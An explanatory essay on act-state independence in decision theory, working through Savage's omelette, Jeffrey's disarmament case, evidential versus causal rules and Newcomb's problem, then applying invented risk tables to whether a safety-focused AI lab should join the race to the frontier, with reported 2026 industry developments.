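# Evaluating AI lab strategies that change the risks they are judged against

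## Acts, states and the assumption that states do not depend on acts

AI companies and governments have to choose safety strategies without knowing how the technology will develop. Many of them reason, formally or not, in the way recommended by decision theory, the study of how to choose when the results depend on facts the chooser is unsure of. An AI company, or lab, lists the ways things might go, gives each a probability, and works out how well each of its options would do in each case. Suppose a lab decides there is an 80 percent chance (an invented figure) that powerful AI will arrive soon anyway, and uses that number to score three options: build such a system itself, hold back, or publish what it knows. If the lab builds, its rivals may speed up to keep pace, and if it publishes, they may need less time to build their own. The 80 percent may then be right for only one of the three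 options.

### Savage's framework

The standard form of the calculation goes back to *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954), by the statistician Leonard Savage. It starts from a person who must choose one of several acts. A state is a description of one way the world might be, with nothing relevant missing. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person. An act is a mathematical function that assigns one consequence to each state.

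In Savage's example, someone has broken five good eggs into a bowl for an omelette, and you offer to finish making it. A sixth egg lies beside the bowl. It may be rotten, and it will go to waste if you don't use it now. The table below lists Savage's three acts, two states and six consequences. The numbers in brackets are invented utilities, which measure how much you value each consequence.

| Act | Egg is good | Egg is rotten |
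|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette (10) | no omelette, five good eggs lost (0) |
| Break it into a saucer first | six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash (9) | five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash (7) |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, one good egg lost (7) | five-egg omelette (8) |

Each row is an act, and Savage treats two acts with identical rows as the same act.

To compare the rows, the cook needs a probability for each state. An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities in its row, each weighted by the probability of its column. If the cook thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the egg is rotten, the bowl scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.0. The saucer scores 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 7 = 8.8, and throwing the egg away scores 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 8 = 7.1, so the bowl is best. At a 20 percent chance, the bowl scores 8.0 and the saucer is best at 8.6. The break-even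 probability, at which the bowl and saucer tie, is one in eight.

Some choices need no probabilities. Suppose the cook has a fourth act, which is to break the egg into a saucer and then discard it whatever it looks like. This has the same result as throwing the egg away, except that the cook also has a saucer to wash. Throwing the egg away is therefore better in both states, which means it dominates the fourth act, and the rule of dominance is to choose the dominating act. The rule is attractive because people who disagree completely about the egg can still agree on this choice.

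Savage's scheme can also include further uncertainties and later decisions. If the cook doesn't know whether one bad egg would spoil the other five, Savage splits the two states into four, one for each combination of whether the egg is bad and whether a bad egg would spoil the rest. If a ruined omelette would force a new decision about breakfast, he includes that decision in the act, so a whole plan such as "break it into the bowl and, if that goes wrong, have toast" counts as one act.

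### Act-state independence

Nothing the cook does will change whether the egg was already rotten when he walked in, so he can use the same 10 percent probability that it is rotten in every row. This is act-state independence, the assumption that the probability of each state is the same whichever act the person chooses. Formally, for any two available acts A and B and any state S, the probability of S if the person does A equals the probability of S if the person does B.

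Savage's set-up requires that states not depend on acts, because it assigns a single probability to each state, whichever act is chosen. Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, counts this condition among the "quite stringent" ones that Savage imposes, and explains that it allows the same probabilities to be used for every act. Dominance also relies on it. If one act has a better outcome than another in every state, and each state has the same probability under both acts, then the first act must have the higher weighted average. This doesn't follow if the probabilities differ between the acts.

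A student who is deciding whether to study for an exam shows how badly this can go. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives, he reasons that if he is going to pass, studying is wasted effort, and that if he is going to fail, studying is wasted effort too. So he had better not study. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook, puts utilities and probabilities on a case of the same kind:

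| Act | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 (probability 0.9) | −8 (probability 0.1) |
| Don't study | 5 (probability 0.2) | −2 (probability 0.8) |

Not studying is better by 4 for a student who passes and by 6 for one who fails. It therefore has the higher expected utility whenever both acts are given the same probability of passing. But the probability of passing is act-dependent, meaning that it differs between acts. With the same utilities and the correct probability for each act, studying scores 1 × 0.9 − 8 × 0.1 = 0.1 and not studying scores 5 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6. The first comparison was wrong because it treated passing and failing as independent of the act, as the condition of the egg is.

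Savage's axioms, the rules about preference from which he derives his method, also depend on this assumption. According to the best known of them, the sure-thing principle, if two acts lead to the same consequence whenever some event fails to happen, the choice between them should not depend on what that consequence is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* objects that this is reasonable only if the acts do not affect the probabilities of the states. If one act makes the shared consequence more likely, it matters whether that consequence is good or bad. The entry also finds the method circular, because Savage wanted to work out a person's probabilities from her preferences among acts, but whoever draws up the table must already know which states she believes to be independent of her acts.

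One can often restore independence by redrawing the columns. If a smoker is deciding whether to quit, her lifespan depends on her choice, so it can't label the columns. Savage would instead need columns for how her body is disposed to react to smoke, which doesn't depend on whether she quits. The philosopher David Lewis made this into a general method in 1981. He called his columns dependency hypotheses, each of which is a full statement of what would happen under every available act.

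For the student there are four such states: she passes either way, she passes only if she studies, she passes only if she doesn't, or she fails either way. Suppose she gives these probabilities of 20, 70, 0 and 10 percent, which fit the textbook's figures. Studying then scores 0.1 and not studying −0.6, as before, but both rows now use the same probabilities. Not studying no longer dominates, because it does worse in the state where she passes only if she studies. This repair requires her to have an opinion about how her result depends on her work, which the simple pass-or-fail table did not.

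### Three formulas

"The probability of S if the person does A" can mean different things, and so can "independent". *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* distinguishes three senses of independence. States are logically independent of acts if every state could occur with every act. They are probabilistically independent if learning that the person does A does not change the probability of S. They are causally independent if doing A has no influence on whether S comes about. Passing and failing are logically independent of studying, since students who study sometimes fail and students who don't sometimes pass, but they are not probabilistically or causally independent of it.

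That leaves three ways to weight the columns. In each formula, A is the act being assessed, S is a state, Σ means summing over all states, and u(A, S) is the utility of A's consequence in S.

*Savage-style assessment:* EU(A) = Σ P(S) × u(A, S)

Here P(S) is the probability of the state with no mention of the act. Every act gets the same one.

*Evidential decision theory:* EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)

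P(S | A), the probability of S given that the person does A, is defined as the probability that S and A are both true, divided by the probability of A. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey published a rule that uses this probability in 1965. According to *Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter with the same title as Bradley's survey, Savage saw that his method fails when states depend on acts, so he required them to be independent. Jeffrey worried that people might be unable to find states that meet this requirement, and wanted a rule that would work without it.

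*Causal decision theory:* EU(A) = Σ P(A > S) × u(A, S)

A > S means "if the person did A, S would hold", and P(A > S) is the probability that this statement is true. Robert Stalnaker proposed the formula in a letter to Lewis in 1972. Lewis's version, which uses dependency hypotheses as columns, leads to the same choices in ordinary cases.

For the omelette, all three formulas give the same scores, because the cook's choice neither affects the egg nor is evidence about it. For the student, the evidential and causal formulas give the same scores as each other but different scores from the first formula, provided that studying is correlated with passing only because it helps. The evidential and causal formulas can give different scores when an act is a sign of a state without causing it. The *Causal Decision Theory* entry explains the difference between a sign and a cause with a coin that may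 be biased. If the first toss lands heads, heads becomes more likely on the second, since the coin may well favour heads, but the first toss does not affect the second. Philosophers dispute whether being a sign of a good state should count in an act's favour when the act does not cause that state.

### The choices of labs and governments

In the AI cases, the decision-maker is usually a lab and sometimes a government. A lab may choose whether to compete at the frontier, by building models that are among the most capable in the world at the time, or to pause while others continue. It may also choose whether to release a model with open weights. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and if they are open, anyone can download, run and modify the model. Misuse of such models is harder to prevent and trace, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*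 (2026), a summary of that year's International AI Safety Report. The main choice for governments is whether to race a rival state or seek an agreement with it.

Many labs have also published a safety framework, a policy on which safeguards the lab will apply at each level of model capability. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with one, more than twice as many as a year earlier. Savage counted a whole plan as one decision, so a framework is a single act in his sense, even though the precautions it requires depend on what a model turns out to be able to do.

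The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines states as things outside the decision maker's control that influence the outcome. Some of what worries labs fits that definition well enough. For instance, how hard it is to make a very capable system safe is largely a fact about the technology. But people decide how fast competitors move, whether a government steps in and whether another lab releases similar weights, and they may decide partly in response to what the lab does. A lab that treats "rivals get there soon" as a state, with the same probability for every act, needs some reason to think that its rivals wouldn't react.

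Some of the tables for these cases show catastrophe risk, the probability of a catastrophe if the decision maker takes a given act in a given state. Lower numbers are better, so an act dominates when its number is lower in every column. The arithmetic is otherwise the same as in the other tables. Suppose, with invented figures, that an act carries a 10 percent risk if rivals arrive soon and a 2 percent risk if they don't. If the chance that they arrive soon is 70 percent, the overall risk is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 percent. If the act itself raises that chance to 90 percent, the overall risk is 9.2 percent, although both numbers in the row stay the same.

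Other tables contain value scores, which count the benefits of AI as well as its harms, and higher scores are better. Risk and value scores can rank the same acts differently, because the act with the lowest risk may also give up most of the benefits.

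## Arming or disarming: one example under three decision rules

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who published the evidential rule in 1965, used nuclear disarmament to show how dominance can go wrong. A government must choose whether to arm with nuclear weapons or disarm, and the possible states are war and peace. An advocate of disarmament may argue that war is less terrible without nuclear weapons and peace is better without them, so the government should disarm however likely war is. Jeffrey discusses arguments of this form in *The Logic of Decision* under the heading "Dominance, and a Fallacy".

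According to *Commonplaces and Comments 5* (2011), a blog post on the passage, the exact utilities don't matter to the advocate as long as disarming has the higher utility in each column. The figures in this table fit that pattern, but they are illustrative and not Jeffrey's own. The numbers in brackets are the probabilities of each state if the government performs the act.

| Act | War | Peace |
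|---|---|---|
| Arm | −100 (probability 0.1) | 0 (probability 0.9) |
| Disarm | −50 (probability 0.8) | 50 (probability 0.2) |

Disarming scores 50 more than arming in both columns, so it would also score 50 more overall if the government used any single probability of war for both rows. But nuclear weapons may deter an attack, and in this example they cut the probability of war from 0.8 to 0.1. Arming then scores 0.1 × −100 + 0.9 × 0 = −10 and disarming scores 0.8 × −50 + 0.2 × 50 = −30, so arming is better by 20.

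*Commonplaces and Comments 5* quotes Jeffrey's diagnosis that the argument for disarming lacks a premise, act-state independence. Deterrence is a reason to doubt that premise.

However, arming is not justified merely because weapons deter war. Call the probability of war *a* if the government arms and *d* if it disarms. Arming scores −100*a* and disarming scores 50 − 100*d*, so arming is better only if *d* exceeds *a* by more than 0.5. If disarming raised the probability of war from 10 to 55 percent, weapons would be a strong deterrent, but the government should still disarm.

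Jeffrey suggests that the advocate of disarmament could accept that weapons deter attacks but reply that they also make accidental war more likely. If accidents raised the probability of war under arming from 0.1 to 0.3, both acts would score −30. If accidents cancelled out deterrence entirely, the missing premise would be true and disarming would win by 50 again. Her case would then depend on how common such accidents are, which was not part of the original argument.

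### Redrawing the columns

The government can keep Savage's single set of probabilities by labeling its columns with dependency hypotheses, as the student could for her exam. Two acts and two outcomes give four such hypotheses.

| Act | War either way (0.1) | Peace either way (0.2) | War only if it disarms (0.7) | War only if it arms (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | −100 | 0 | 0 | −100 |
| Disarm | −50 | 50 | −50 | 50 |

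Arming scores 0.1 × −100 = −10, since its other terms are zero. Disarming scores 0.1 × −50 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.7 × −50 = −30. The scores are the same as before, but disarming no longer dominates, because it does worse if war would happen only if the country disarmed. The 0.7 at the top of that column is the government's confidence in deterrence.

The repair requires the government to have more opinions than its decision needs. It began with two probabilities of war, 0.1 if it arms and 0.8 if it disarms, and several sets of column probabilities fit them. For example, it could give war either way a probability of 0, peace either way 0.1, war only if it disarms 0.8, and war only if it arms 0.1. On this view, weapons cause every war that an armed government fights, while on the original view they never cause one. Savage's method requires the government to choose between the two views, even though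 both give scores of −10 and −30.

The number of columns also grows fast. Each hypothesis assigns one outcome to each act, so the number of hypotheses is the number of outcomes raised to the power of the number of acts. Adding partial disarmament as a third act and limited war as a third outcome increases the table from 4 columns to 27. Five acts and four outcomes give 1,024 columns, which require 1,023 probabilities, since the last one follows from the rest. A table of each outcome's probability under each act would require only 15.

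One can often merge columns, as Schmidtz and Wright (2008) do in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* for a smoker who doesn't know whether smoking causes cancer. They replace the columns for getting cancer and not getting it with columns for whether smoking causes it. The smoker's decision depends on whether it does, and he can't change that.

The government could likewise use one column for "weapons prevent a war that would otherwise happen", with a probability of 0.7, and another for "weapons make no difference", with a probability of 0.3. In the second case, the chance of war is one in three whatever the government does, so arming is worth about −33.3 and disarming about 16.7. The totals are again −10 for arming and −30 for disarming. Using two columns also makes it easier to see that the government should arm if it is more than 50 percent confident that weapons would prevent a war.

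### Jeffrey's probabilities for acts

Jeffrey's own solution keeps war and peace as the columns. As Schmidtz and Wright describe it, he supplements the table of utilities with a second table that lists the probability of each state given each act. According to Skyrms's *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (1990), Jeffrey wanted to handle states that depend on acts without using causal notions.

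This required a different idea of an act. Savage's theory assigns probabilities to states but not to acts. In Jeffrey's theory, an act is a proposition, a statement that can be true or false, and choosing an act means making its proposition true. So "the government arms" has a probability, just as "war breaks out" does. Suppose the government thinks it is 60 percent likely to arm, and 6 percent likely to arm and then go to war. The probability of war given arming is 0.06 divided by 0.6, or 0.1.

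In *Decision*, a later draft chapter, Jeffrey defines the desirability of a proposition as the utility one expects given that it is true. Arming has a desirability of −10 and disarming −30. Propositions that nobody can affect also have desirabilities on this scale, so a person can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one. While the government is undecided, it expects a utility of 0.6 × −10 + 0.4 × −30 = −18, so it would be good news to learn that it was going to arm and bad news to learn that it was going to disarm. The evidential rule is to choose the act that would be the best news.

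Skyrms sees this as an advantage when decisions come in a series. Buying missiles may be a possible consequence of this year's election, an option next year and a fact the year after. In Jeffrey's system it is the same proposition throughout, and only its probability changes. The drawback is that a probability given an act is undefined if the act has a probability of zero, so a government that is certain it will arm can't use this definition to say how likely war would be if it disarmed. Some theorists reject probabilities for acts, and Skyrms mentions Wolfgang Spohn as a vigorous opponent.

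### When arming is only a sign of war

The evidential and causal rules agree about the arms example because deterrence makes arming both a cause and a sign of peace. To make the rules disagree, we can swap the two rows of utilities and assume that weapons don't affect whether war breaks out. Arming then makes the country better off whether or not there is a war, perhaps by shortening a war and adding to the country's prestige in peacetime.

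Suppose also that governments that arm go to war far more often, because of a hidden common cause. Some foreign ministries are full of hardliners, who lobby for weapons and also provoke neighbouring countries. The probability of war is then 0.8 given that a government arms and 0.1 given that it disarms. All these figures are invented.

| Act | War | Peace | Evidential score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | −50 (probability 0.8) | 50 (probability 0.2) | −30 |
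| Disarm | −100 (probability 0.1) | 0 (probability 0.9) | −10 |

The evidential rule favours disarming, which has an expected utility of −10, compared with −30 for arming. The causal rule favours arming. In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1981, first published in 1978), Gibbard and Harper start from the idea that a rational person asks, for each act, what would happen if she did it. Dorst's *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* sets out their formula, which is essentially Stalnaker's. Weapons have no effect on war in this example, so war would be equally probable after either act. Arming is better by 50 whether or not there is a war, so it is better by 50 overall.

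The evidential rule treats each act as something one might learn about oneself, while the causal rule treats it as something one might bring about. Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* illustrates the difference with a Rolex. Learning that I own one is evidence that I'm rich, but buying one would make me poorer.

Causal decision theory has several versions. *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (Joyce 2009) uses Lewis's dependency hypotheses. Joyce holds that people should choose acts that causally promote good outcomes, even if those acts are signs of bad outcomes that they don't cause. Skyrms also averages over causal hypotheses.

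Lewis wrote in 1981 that causal decision theorists "differ mainly in matters of emphasis and formulation". Rabinowicz recalls in *Letters from Long Ago* that he found this too ecumenical and wrote a paper to show that Lewis's theory differed from Howard Sobel's. The versions agree about the hardliners, because weapons have no effect on whether there is war. The only dependency hypotheses with any probability are therefore war either way and peace either way, and arming dominates under both.

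Skyrms also shows that the evidential score of an act is the causal score the act would have if the person had just learned that she was going to do it. For the government with hardliners, this gives four numbers.

| What the government has learned | Score of arming | Score of disarming |
|---|---|---|
| It will arm, so war has a probability of 0.8 | −30 | −80 |
| It will disarm, so war has a probability of 0.1 | 40 | −10 |

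Arming is better by 50 in each row. The evidential rule uses a different probability of war for each act, so it compares −30 from the top row with −10 from the bottom row. A causal theorist objects that the government can't move from one row to the other by changing its mind about weapons, because that would not remove the hardliners.

The wrong columns can hide this. Suppose the government labels them "the outcome fits the act", meaning war after arming or peace after disarming, and "the outcome doesn't fit". Arming is then worth −50 if the outcome fits and 50 if it doesn't, while disarming is worth 0 and −100, so neither act dominates. The probability of a fit is 0.8 given arming and 0.9 given disarming, so the columns look almost independent of the act. But if war is coming anyway, the government's choice determines whether the outcome fits. Schmidtz and Wright give the same warning about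 columns that record whether someone has predicted an act correctly. Whoever draws up the table has to judge what the acts influence, which Skyrms calls an exercise of causal judgment. When the columns are chosen this way, Savage's method is a form of the causal rule.

Defenders of the evidential rule can point out that governments that disarm do better on average, scoring −10 against −30 for those that arm. Better average results are also the main attraction of taking one box in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. You can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor who is right 90 percent of the time has put the million in the opaque box only if he expected you to take that box alone. By Schmidtz and Wright's calculation, taking one box is worth $900,000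 under the evidential rule, and taking both is worth $101,000. The causal rule favours taking both, because the contents of the boxes are already fixed.

Another of Nozick's cases makes the evidential rule look much worse. Joe knows that his father is either Stu, who died of a hereditary disease, or Tom, who didn't have it. The disease is genetically linked to a taste for academic life. Joe wants to be an academic, but he reasons that if he becomes an athlete, he is less likely to be Stu's son. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose a career on that basis, since Joe can't change who his father is.

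Real decision makers may not know whether a correlation is causal. In Newcomb's problem, Schmidtz and Wright would take both boxes if they knew that their choice had no influence on the contents, but they see reason to take one if they can't rule that out. The government may have a similar doubt about arming. If arming raises the probability of war from 0.1 to 0.8, arming scores −30 and disarming −10. If the hardliners explain the whole correlation, and the government is as likely to arm as to disarm, the overall probability of war is 0.45, so arming scores 5 and disarming −45. Under the causal rule, the two acts tie when the government thinks thech​ance that the correlation is causal is five in seven, or about 71 percent. Below that, the rule favours arming.

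### The reply from self-knowledge

Some defenders of the evidential rule deny that it gives bad advice in cases like the hardliners'. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a common cause can affect a deliberate choice only through the chooser's beliefs and desires, so once she knows her motives, she learns nothing more about the hidden cause from her act. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, because she might feel the cause's effect as an urge, or tickle, before she acts.

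To see how it works, suppose that half of all governments have hardliners. Of every 16 governments with hardliners, 15 arm, and of every 16 without them, one arms. The probability of war is 0.85 with hardliners and 0.05 without them, whether or not the government arms. These invented figures produce the same correlation as before, 0.8 given arming and 0.1 given disarming. This is how the evidential scores change when the government finds out about its own ministry:

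| What the government knows | Arm | Disarm |
|---|---|---|
| Not whether it has hardliners | −30 | −10 |
| It has hardliners | −35 | −85 |
| It has no hardliners | 45 | −5 |

Whatever it learns, the evidential rule now favours arming by 50, just as the causal rule does. Statisticians say the common cause "screens off" the act from the outcome, meaning the two are uncorrelated once the cause is known.

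Jeffrey works through a similar case from the statistician R. A. Fisher, who urged scientists in the 1950s to take seriously the idea that one gene inclines people both to smoke and to get lung cancer. In Jeffrey's figures, people with the bad form of the gene have a 90 percent chance of smoking and a 20 percent chance of cancer. For people with the good form, the chances are 50 percent and 1 percent. A smoker who thinks he has a 30 percent chance of having the bad form finds continuing 1.8 units less desirable than quitting. If he became certain which form he had, he would find continuing more desirable than quitting, by 4.2 units for the bad form and 4.96 units for the good form.

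Jeffrey concludes that this smoker isn't really making a decision. On Fisher's hypothesis, he is trying to find out which choice his genes have already determined. In a genuine decision, Jeffrey argues, the probability of an outcome given an act stays constant while the person becomes more or less likely to do the act. Deterrence passes this test because the probability of war given arming stays at 0.1 as the government leans towards arming. With the hidden hardliners, this probability moves from 0.8 to either 0.85 or 0.05 as the government learns about itself. Jeffrey can therefore tell a cause from a mere sign by how probabilities change, without making causation part of his rule.

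He also complains that problems of this kind contain too much information. Suppose the government knows the probability of war given each act, and also knows that eight in nine governments that go to war had armed. If it applies that figure to itself, its own probability of arming must be exactly one half, before it has even considered whether to arm. An ordinary decision problem does not fix that probability in advance.

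Causal theorists answer that a decision rule shouldn't depend on so much self-knowledge. A government may not know how many hardliners it has or how much they have influenced its reasoning, and in that case the evidential rule still favours disarming. The causal rule favours arming without this information.

*Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* distinguishes a person's choices from her acts. Perfect knowledge of her own motives removes the correlation between her choices and the states she can't affect, but it removes the correlation between her acts and those states only if her acts reliably follow her choices. Suppose a president who understands her own motives orders the country to disarm, but hardliners in the army sometimes hide the warheads. News that the country had really disarmed would still be evidence that the hardliners are weak and war is unlikely, even though disarming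 does nothing to prevent war.

The evidential theorist might say that the president's act is only to give the order, since that is all she controls. Decision analysts often redescribe options this way. Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, gives the example of someone who wants to see a film but can get there only by bus, and thinks there is a 50 percent chance of a bus strike. Analysts would describe the option as trying to go. Pollock finds this inadequate as a general answer, because he thinks a person can't be certain of performing any act, and may even be unable to try. If he is right, there is always some chance that a person won't do what she chooses. That chance may be too small to matter in most decisions, but a government that acts through a large bureaucracy can't assume that it is.

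Skyrms considers an even stronger kind of self-knowledge, in which a person is sure that she will maximise causal expected utility and so knows that she will choose the dominant act when one exists. A government with this self-knowledge would be certain that it will arm. The probability of war given disarming would then be undefined, so the evidential rule could no longer recommend disarming. But this reconciles the two rules only by assuming that the person follows the causal one.

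Skyrms also describes a case in which the rules still disagree at the end of deliberation. A "nice demon" always correctly predicts which of two acts you will do. If you do what he predicted, you get 1 for the first act or 2 for the second, and otherwise you get nothing. Suppose you begin 90 percent sure that you will do the first act. The evidential scores stay at 1 for the first act and 2 for the second, because each act is certain to match its prediction. If you nevertheless settle on the first act, you become certain that the demon predicted it. Its causal score is then 1, and the second act's is 0, because switching would leave you with nothing.

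Skyrms uses this case to prove that no coherent and continuous process of deliberation can make the two rules agree for every set of starting beliefs. Skyrms grants that the proof may not be decisive, because a defender of the evidential rule could say that some kinds of rational person should never have started with those beliefs. The reply from self-knowledge therefore works for the well-informed government with hardliners, but not for every case in which an act is a sign of something it doesn't cause.

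### What choices reveal about beliefs

An outsider might hope to learn from a government's choices whether it believes its weapons deter. Savage's theorem seems to offer a way. If a person's preferences among acts obey his axioms, she chooses as if she had one probability for each state and one utility for each consequence, and her preferences determine those probabilities. One might naturally infer that she doesn't think her acts affect the states.

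Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, shows that this inference fails. The same preferences also fit a different description, in which the probabilities of the states differ from act to act, provided that the utilities differ between acts as well. His example has three states and two acts, which pay the following amounts:

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 49 | 25 | 1 |
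| g | 2 | 2 | 32 |

On the usual description, the person values each amount at face value and gives the three states probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, whichever act she chooses. She therefore values act f the same as a sure 25, and act g the same as a sure 8.

On the other description, f makes the probabilities 12/35, 17/35 and 6/35, and she values an amount under f at its square root. Her expected utility is 7 × 12/35 + 5 × 17/35 + 1 × 6/35 = 5, which is the utility of a sure 25. Act g makes the probabilities 0, 1/2 and 1/2, and she values an amount under g at its logarithm to base 2. Her expected utility is 1 × 0 + 1 × 1/2 + 5 × 1/2 = 3, which is the utility of a sure 8. Both descriptions make f worth 25 and g worth 8, and Baccelli shows how to make them agree on all her other acts too. An observer who sees only her choices therefore can't tell whether she thinks her acts affect the states.

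Economists study situations where the second description is natural. A manager may be able to make high profits more likely by working harder, but she dislikes the effort. Her act changes both the probabilities and how much she enjoys the results. If the two changes exactly offset each other, she will choose as if she believed she had no influence over profits.

Theorists already knew of a related problem, which arises when utilities differ between states. If an observer doubles the probability of war and halves every utility in the war column, war contributes the same amount to each act's score as before. If the observer also makes a matching change to the peace column, the government's choices stay the same. Baccelli notes that one can describe everyone who obeys Savage's axioms as having the same probabilities, even though they choose differently.

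If a person's probabilities vary with her acts but her utilities don't, her preferences will in general violate Savage's axioms, and an observer could notice the violation in her choices. But a person can also obey every axiom and still believe that her acts change the probabilities. Baccelli's result is about what an observer can infer, and he says that act-dependence raises different questions for the person making the decision. A government weighing whether to arm can estimate directly how likely war is under each act, without having to infer its beliefs from its past choices.

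## Joining the race to the frontier in order to make it safer

People who worry that AI could cause a catastrophe founded some of the companies that now build the most capable models. Their usual argument is that someone else will build powerful AI if they don't, so careful developers should be among the leaders. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best-known example. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. In a passage quoted by the Hacker News commenter kouteiheika, Anthropic calls its position a "calculated bet", reasoning that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. By saying "regardless", Anthropic assumes act-state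 independence, meaning that its own choice does not affect whether powerful AI is coming.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive argues that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on how carefully developers train, test and restrain their systems, so it isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll (Amodei, 2026). He and his co-founders thought that a careful company could make everyone's models less risky than they would be if the company didn't exist. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", other companies can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and they may copy its practices to compete for staff. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he writes, the companies almost always become much more interested in those practices.

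Amodei says this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he acknowledges "a real tension". A leading company can push its rivals harder to improve, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He also thinks stopping AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

### The entry calculation

A careful lab that enters the race can make powerful AI less dangerous whenever it arrives. If the lab becomes the leader, the most capable models will have better safeguards. Rivals may also imitate its precautions, and governments may take its advice more seriously than an outsider's. But the lab's research may make powerful AI arrive earlier, which leaves everyone less time for safety work, and the added competition may push other labs to hurry or neglect safety.

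The table below gives the catastrophe risk for each act, with invented figures.

| Act | Powerful AI arrives early | Powerful AI arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| Enter | 20% | 5% |
| Stay out | 30% | 10% |

Entering dominates staying out because the risk is lower whether or not early arrival happens. If the chance of early arrival is 40 percent whatever the lab does, the risk is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 5 = 11 percent if the lab enters and 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 10 = 18 percent if it stays out.

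Now suppose entry makes early arrival more likely. If the chance of early arrival after entry is *q*, the risk of entering is 5 percent plus 15 percent times *q*. Entry becomes the worse choice only if this exceeds 18 percent, so the lab would have to raise the chance of early arrival from 40 percent to more than 13/15, or about 87 percent.

That seemingly comfortable margin depends on the invented 40 percent. If early arrival had only a 10 percent chance without the lab, staying out would carry a risk of 12 percent, and entering would be worse if it raised that chance above about 47 percent. If early arrival were at least 50 percent likely without the lab, entering could never be worse, because staying out would carry a risk of at least 20 percent and entering can't carry more than that. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that powerful AI is coming soon anyway.

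The margin also depends on how much the lab reduces the risks. Suppose the risks after entry are 27 and 9 percent instead of 20 and 5. Entering still dominates, but if the chance of early arrival when the lab stays out is still 40 percent, entering is worse once *q* exceeds 50 percent, so an increase of just over 10 percentage points would reverse the decision.

Using dependency hypotheses as the columns makes the disagreement easier to see. Here *x* is the probability that powerful AI will arrive early only if the lab enters.

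| Act | Early either way (0.4) | Late either way (0.6 − *x*) | Early only if the lab enters (*x*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| Stay out | 30% | 10% | 10% |

Entering no longer dominates, because it does worse in the last column. The two acts tie when *x* is about 0.47, the same break-even point as before. A supporter of entry could argue that a lab at the frontier might persuade governments to slow the whole industry, and so add a fourth column in which powerful AI arrives early only if the lab stays out. Each percentage point of probability in that column would cancel one in the acceleration column.

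A lab can also join the race without trying to lead it. The next table adds this option and lists a separate probability of early arrival for each act, again with invented figures.

| Act | Risk if early | Risk if late | Chance of early arrival | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 30% | 10% | 40% | 18% |
| Enter and stay just behind the leaders | 24% | 7% | 50% | 15.5% |
| Enter and lead | 20% | 5% | 90% | 18.5% |

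In this example, leading has the lowest figure in both risk columns but the highest overall risk. It would be safer than following only if it kept the chance of early arrival below 70 percent. Amodei's tension is about the choice between leading and following, because he thinks that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Anthropic has sometimes taken a stronger line. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised it for commenting that "you can't do safety from second place". In a reply to Calvin, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei accepts that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, but writes that the forces behind the Race to the Top are "hugely more effective" for a company at the frontier.

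### Whether rivals and governments follow

Some evidence suggests that rivals imitate safety practices. Anthropic published the first safety framework of its kind in 2023, and many other companies have published one since. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Later that month, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined Anthropic in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says advocates similar steps. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) says the accord covers safety controls and audits, sets no penalties and does not limit how fast labs develop AI.

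Other evidence is mixed. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment and Meta rose from sixth to fourth place overall. But xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all received failing grades. These rankings don't show whether Anthropic's example caused any of the improvements. Mistral, whose models have open weights, told Axios that the index penalises open-source work (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

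Companies can also follow one another in the wrong direction. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses of their models but gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, describes a more general version of this problem: when companies loosen their safety commitments, AI development speeds up, and the faster pace gives them a reason to loosen their commitments further.

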